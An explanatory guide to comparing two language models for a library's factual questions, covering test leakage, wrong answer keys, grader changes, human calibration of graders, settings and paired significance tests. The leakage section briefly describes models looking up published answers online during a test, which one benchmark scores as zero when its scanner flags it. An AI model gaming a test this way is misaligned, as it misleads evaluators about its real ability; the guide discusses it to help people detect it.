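A fair comparison requires giving both models the same questions, recording the test conditions, checking the grader against human judgments, and comparing the models question by question. Each step is simple, but several published results show that skipping one can change which model looks better.

Suppose a library wants to choose between two models, A and B, to answer its staff's factual questions. It puts 1,000 questions to each model with web search off, optional and forced, at two effort settings (the model's default and its highest), and runs everything three times:

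1,000 questions × 2 models × 3 search conditions × 2 effort settings × 3 runs = 36,000 answers

At an average of 2,000 output tokens per answer and $50 per million tokens, the output would cost about $3,600, plus search fees. Dropping the highest effort setting and the repeats would cut the number of answers to 6,000 and the output cost to $600.

The library can score each model's decisions about when to search if it tests all three search conditions. The second effort setting is worth including because extra reasoning can lead to more wrong answers, as it did for GPT-5 mini.

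Before running any tests, the library writes down which comparison will decide between the models. It chooses search optional at default effort, because that is how the staff will use them. Without this step, the library could pick a winner by chance. There are six combinations of search and effort, and if the models were equally good, the chance of a "significant" difference in at least one combination at the usual 5% level would be about 26% (1 − 0.95^6, treating the six as independent).

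### Questions the models haven't already seen

The library takes 800 questions from a published test and writes 200 more based on its readers' enquiries. The new questions help detect leakage, where a model's training data included the test questions and answers.

A memory test should ask about facts that are in the training data. But if a model has learned the test questions themselves, its score will overstate how well it knows the millions of other facts the questions are supposed to represent. For example, Artificial Analysis (2025) published 600 of the 6,000 questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience. A model that would otherwise answer 40% of the questions correctly would score 46% if it had learned the answers to all 600.

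One check is to compare a model's scores on published and unpublished questions. The close match that Artificial Analysis found for version 1.1 (a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, with public scores 0.2 points lower on average) is reassuring, but it leaves several possibilities open:

- Artificial Analysis made the comparison when it released the new public set, so models had hardly had a chance to train on it. The result mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard, which makes it a good baseline for later checks.
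- An average can hide a single offender. If one model gained 17 points from leakage and the other 85 gained nothing, the average would move by only 0.2 points.
- A correlation can be very high when the models differ widely in ability. If their net scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.991 still allows typical differences of about 4 points between a model's two scores.
- Leakage of both sets would leave no gap at all. Every test of a closed model sends the private questions to the company that runs it, and outsiders can't verify what happens to them afterwards.

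The library therefore measures how far each model's score drops from the published questions to the library's own. The library's questions may be harder, so it checks whether A's score drops further than B's. With only 200 new questions, each model's drop has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so this check can detect only serious leakage.

Search is another source of leakage, because a model can find the published answers online during the test. According to Artificial Analysis, the programming test FrontierCode 2.0 scores any attempt zero if its scanner flags the attempt for looking up the solution. The library can do something similar by searching its logs for the test's name and the page that hosts the questions.

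Models' training data also ends at different dates. A model trained more recently has an advantage on recent facts, which is useful to the staff but is little evidence of how well it remembers older ones. Jackson and colleagues considered this effect minimal in the first AA-Omniscience, because fewer than 2% of the questions had answers that first became public in 2025. The library can record when the answer to each of its questions first became public, and check whether one model's lead comes mostly from the questions with the latest dates.

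### Questions that are too easy or have the wrong answer

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer separate them. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped three widely used tests (MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench) from its Intelligence Index. VentureBeat presented the change as part of a wider problem of tests becoming obsolete almost as quickly as models improve.

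Easy questions shrink the measured gap between models. CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, has 70 problems, and seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40 in its Index. If one model leads another by 10 points on those 40 and both solve the other 30, its lead on the full set is only 5.7 points.

The library could remove easy questions after a trial run, but it shouldn't use A or B for the trial. If it kept only questions that A got wrong, A would start at a disadvantage. A third model, preferably from another company, is a safer choice.

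Wrong answer keys matter more as models get better. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 5. Half of its failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 50%. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, about the share that Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, the test will mark 2.7 of the 90 correct answers as wrong. The model will then appear to have 7.7 wrong answers out of 12.7 failures, which raises its measured hallucination rate to 61%. More than a third of its apparent confabulations would come from errors in the answer key.

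To find errors in the answer key, a librarian looks up every question on which A and B give the same answer but the key gives a different one. The models' agreement suggests that the key is wrong, though both may have learned the same common mistake. The librarian should also check a random sample of the other questions. Otherwise the corrections would nearly always raise scores, because no one would be checking for wrong answers that the key accepts.

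### The day the grader changed

On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model that grades AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash after Google deprecated the older model. GPT-5.6 Luna was the test's third grader in nine months.

Artificial Analysis chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment and called the effect on scores small because most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. But the hallucination rate counted for only 4% of the Index at the time, so a 10-point change in that rate would move the Index by 0.4 points.

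At least one published rate moved by about that much. Claude Opus 5's was 50% at its launch, before the change, and about 62% later that summer, after the change, though a different effort setting may explain part of the gap.

A grader can easily have an effect of this size. On the later board, Opus 5 got about 61 questions in 100 right and 24 wrong, and the other 15 were partial answers or abstentions. If a more lenient grader had called four of the wrong answers partial, the rate would have fallen from 62% (24 out of 39) to 51% (20 out of 39), with no change in accuracy.

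For the library, this means grading all 36,000 answers with one version of one grader and keeping the answers, so that it can regrade them if it has to switch graders. An open-weight grader has the advantage that nobody can withdraw it. The grader should also come from a company that makes neither A nor B, in case it favors models from its own company. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis deals with this risk by using judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and always gives the same rubric check to the same judge. Another test, GDP.pdf, doesn't show the judge which model wrote each answer, and the library could easily do the same.

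Programs that grade by fixed rules can be wrong too. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave solutions to SciCode, a test of scientific programming, 60 seconds to run. Some correct solutions took longer and failed. Artificial Analysis then raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the models.

### Checking the grader against people

A grader's agreement with people is more useful as two numbers than as one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the grader marks correct, and specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. Both come from a sample that people have also graded.

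Suppose two librarians grade 400 of A's answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and settle their disagreements by checking sources. They find 240 correct answers, of which the grader accepted 228, and 160 that aren't correct, of which it rejected 144. Sensitivity (q₁) is 95% and specificity (q₀) is 90%. If θ is a model's true accuracy, the grader will report

reported accuracy = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

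and solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (reported accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

When a model's true accuracy is 60%, the grader reports 61%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. They don't cancel for every model, so the same grader would report 27% for a model whose true accuracy is 20% and 86.5% for one at 90%. The measured gap between two models is 85% of the true gap.

A worse problem arises when the grader makes errors at different rates for the two models. Suppose B's true accuracy is 61%, slightly better than A's, but B writes long, qualified answers, and the grader recognizes only 92% of its correct ones. The grader would then report 61% for A and 60% for B, wrongly ranking A first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that in near-ties even a modest leftover bias can lead to a false claim about which model is better, and advises against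 applying one model's correction to another without a good reason. The library therefore needs human grades for 400 answers from each model. At a minute per answer, that is about 13 hours of work for each librarian.

Correcting the score makes it less precise, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a sample. On 1,000 questions, the grader's raw score of 61% has a margin of error of 3.0 points, while the corrected score of 60% has a margin of about 4.6 points. Grading more answers by hand would narrow the corrected score's margin, but not below about 3.6 points with this grader and this many questions.

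The formulas use only two grades, correct and not correct, but the hallucination rate also depends on how the grader separates wrong answers from partial answers and abstentions, which is where the Opus 5 figures may have shifted. The librarians should therefore use all four grades and count each kind of disagreement. If the grader often marks "I'm not certain, but possibly 1924" as wrong where people would call it an abstention, a cautious model's measured hallucination rate will be too high.

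### Settings that change the result

The library records the exact version of each model, since a name such as "GPT-6" can refer to several. It also records the date, the full system prompt, the effort setting and any fallback model.

The system prompt should be the same for both models, and its instructions about guessing matter most. A model that looks knowledgeable when Epoch AI's prompt tells it to guess can look ignorant when Artificial Analysis' prompt invites it to decline. The library tests both models with the instruction it plans to use in practice.

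A score for Claude Fable includes answers from its fallback model, which is why Artificial Analysis (2026) labels it "max with fallback". At the first Fable 5's rate of 9%, the fallback model would answer 90 of the library's 1,000 questions. The combined score is the right one for staff who will use the same service. To study Fable alone, the library would have to drop those 90 questions for both models, because they probably aren't typical and B's score shouldn't include questions that Fable's leaves out.

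Using the same settings for two models doesn't always make a comparison fair. "High" effort can mean very different amounts of reasoning in two models, so comparing both at high isn't inherently fairer than comparing them at other settings. The library compares defaults because its staff will rarely change them. A buyer with a fixed budget would do better to compare the models at settings that cost about the same. Even Artificial Analysis, which aims for identical conditions, uses the developer's recommended temperature if there is one and its own standard temperature otherwise.

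The same choice arises with search. A study that lets each model use its own company's search tool compares two products, so giving both models the same search engine is better for comparing the models themselves. Two versions of GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, differ in a similar way. Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original PDF to each company's document feature, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and adds images of the pages. The tasks are the same, but Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, partly because the judges also differ.

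A fair comparison also needs a rule for technical failures. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and has people review any that still fail. It also gives reasoning models the largest output limit their developers allow. The library follows both practices and puts any remaining blank answers in a separate category, because a server or connection fault shouldn't earn a model credit for abstaining or be counted as a confabulation.

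Dates matter for published scores too. The Intelligence Index went through nine versions between June and early December 2026, including four that began in September. Sebastian Raschka, who uses the Index in an online gallery of models, records the date each time he pulls data because Artificial Analysis revises both the tests and the results. In its own study, the library alternates between A and B over the same few days. If it tested A one week and B the next, a fault like the one that misrouted Claude requests in August 2025 could affect only one of them, and the two models would be searching different versions of any web pages that changed in between.

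### When the developer and an outsider disagree

Figures that developers publish can mislead, though relying on them would be much cheaper. Grok 4.6 is an example, although in this case the developer's figures were the less flattering ones. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (the current name of Grok's developer, xAI) reports an internal test of how often a model makes unsupported or invented claims when asked for information.

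| Model and effort | Hallucination rate in SpaceXAI's test |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 0.98% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.6 (high) | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 3.4% |

Grok 4.6 confabulates more than the model it replaced, by this test. It also did worse on two related tests in the card. Its rate of dishonesty under pressure rose from 0.67% to 1.90%, and its accuracy on questions that take several searches fell from 85.3% to 81.6%. Yet Artificial Analysis reported a gain of 5 points over Grok 4.5 on the Intelligence Index. Both results can be right, because the Index mostly measures other abilities. Someone who read only the Index result could assume the newer model was better in every respect.

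The results for the other two models conflict more directly. SpaceXAI reports a hallucination rate for Opus 4.8 about three times that of GPT-5.5, but on AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 guesses far more often than Opus 4.8.

Several differences between the tests could explain the reversal. AA-Omniscience tests memory alone and uses a different denominator. SpaceXAI ran Grok in Grok Build, its own agent software, and its grader compared statements with retrieved or known facts. If the models could look things up, the test measured both what they remember and how well they report sources. HalluHard showed that a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

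The difference between the two Groks could also be due to chance. SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of queries next to the result, and each model would need about 2,000 for the gap between 0.98% and 1.7% to be clearly larger than chance would produce. With 500 queries each, the models would have given roughly 5 bad responses and 8 or 9.

Averaging two tests with such different results would produce a number that describes neither task. The library should give more weight to the test that is closer to its own use. For staff with search switched on, that may be SpaceXAI's, despite the missing details. Testing the models on the library's own questions would be better than relying on either.

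### How large a difference has to be

Any test uses a sample of the questions it could have asked, so its scores have a margin of error. For a share p based on n responses, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 3,000 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 1.8 points. The hallucination rate is less precise because it uses only the 1,200 responses that weren't correct. At a rate of 50%, its margin is about 2.8 points. These margins account only for the choice of questions, and the Opus 5 example suggests that changing the grader can have an effect several times as large.

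Suppose A gets 620 of the library's 1,000 questions right and B gets 600. The margin of error for each model's accuracy is about 3 points. Because both models answered the same questions, the library can compare them much more precisely than if it treated the two scores as unrelated. Treating them as unrelated would give the difference a margin of 4.3 points, so A's 2-point lead would be almost no evidence that A is more accurate.

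| | B right | B not right |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 560 | 60 |
| A not right | 40 | 340 |

The 900 questions on which the models had the same result can't show which is better. The other 100 can. If the models were equally good, each should win about half of them, and the standard test (McNemar's) measures how far the actual split is from that:

z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2

If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046). The margin of error for the difference falls from 4.3 points to just under 2, which puts A's lead between 0.04 and 3.96 points.

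This is weak evidence, even though it passes the usual threshold of 0.05. An exact calculation, which doesn't rely on the bell curve, gives a p of 0.057 for the same 60 and 40. The library shouldn't base a purchase on a result that is significant under one formula but not another. If it had tested all six conditions and picked this one afterwards, it would need a p below about 0.008. The lead is also no larger than the error that an uneven grader produced in the earlier example.

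The paired test works for accuracy and for the share of all questions answered wrongly. It doesn't work for the hallucination rate, because each model's rate covers only the questions that model missed. A missed 380 and B missed 400, and the two sets only partly overlap. The library should compare wrong answers across all 1,000 questions and report the hallucination rate only to describe each model.

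Running 1,000 questions three times gives a less precise score than running 3,000 different questions once, because a model that gets a question wrong in one run will probably get it wrong in the next. The right method is to average the three results for each question and then compare the models across the 1,000 averages. Even if half of the variation in scores came from randomness between runs, three runs would narrow a model's margin of error only from 3.0 points to 2.5, while 3,000 different questions would narrow it to 1.8. Artificial Analysis runs the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience once but gives the 100 tasks of GDP.pdf five attempts each. Repeating tasks makes sense when new ones are expensive to create. Repeats can also be used to find questions that a model answers differently from one run to the next.

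### What to report

The table uses invented results to show a suitable format for the library's main comparison, in which search is optional and both models run at default effort. The ranges come from a single run, as in the example above. The heading of a real table would give both model versions, the dates, the effort settings, the grader and any fallback.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | A minus B (95% range) |
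|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 62.0% | 60.0% | +2.0 points (0.0 to 4.0) |
| Wrong | 24.0% | 15.0% | +9.0 points (6.2 to 11.8) |
| Declined or partly right | 14.0% | 25.0% | −11.0 points (−13.8 to −8.2) |
| Searches per question | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.7 (−0.8 to −0.6) |
| Output tokens per question, average | 2,900 | 1,200 | +1,700 (1,500 to 1,900) |
| Delay until the full answer, median | 21 s | 14 s | +7 s (6 to 8) |

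Scores should come with a note on whether they are raw or corrected for the grader's errors, and which sources of randomness their uncertainty ranges cover. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* lists several possible sources, including the choice of test questions, repeated runs of the judge, and the sample of answers that people graded. A range that covers only the choice of test questions will make the study look more precise than it was.

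The library should time each answer from sending the question to receiving the whole answer. Artificial Analysis estimates the time for GDP.pdf from the number of tokens and the model's speed, which leaves out the time spent preparing documents. A similar estimate here would leave out the time spent searching. The library should report the median delay, because a few very slow answers can distort an average. For tokens, the average is more useful for estimating the bill, but it's worth also reporting how many tokens the longest 5% of answers used.

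In this example, A gives 2 more right answers per 100 questions but also 9 more wrong ones. The library should choose B if it thinks a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.
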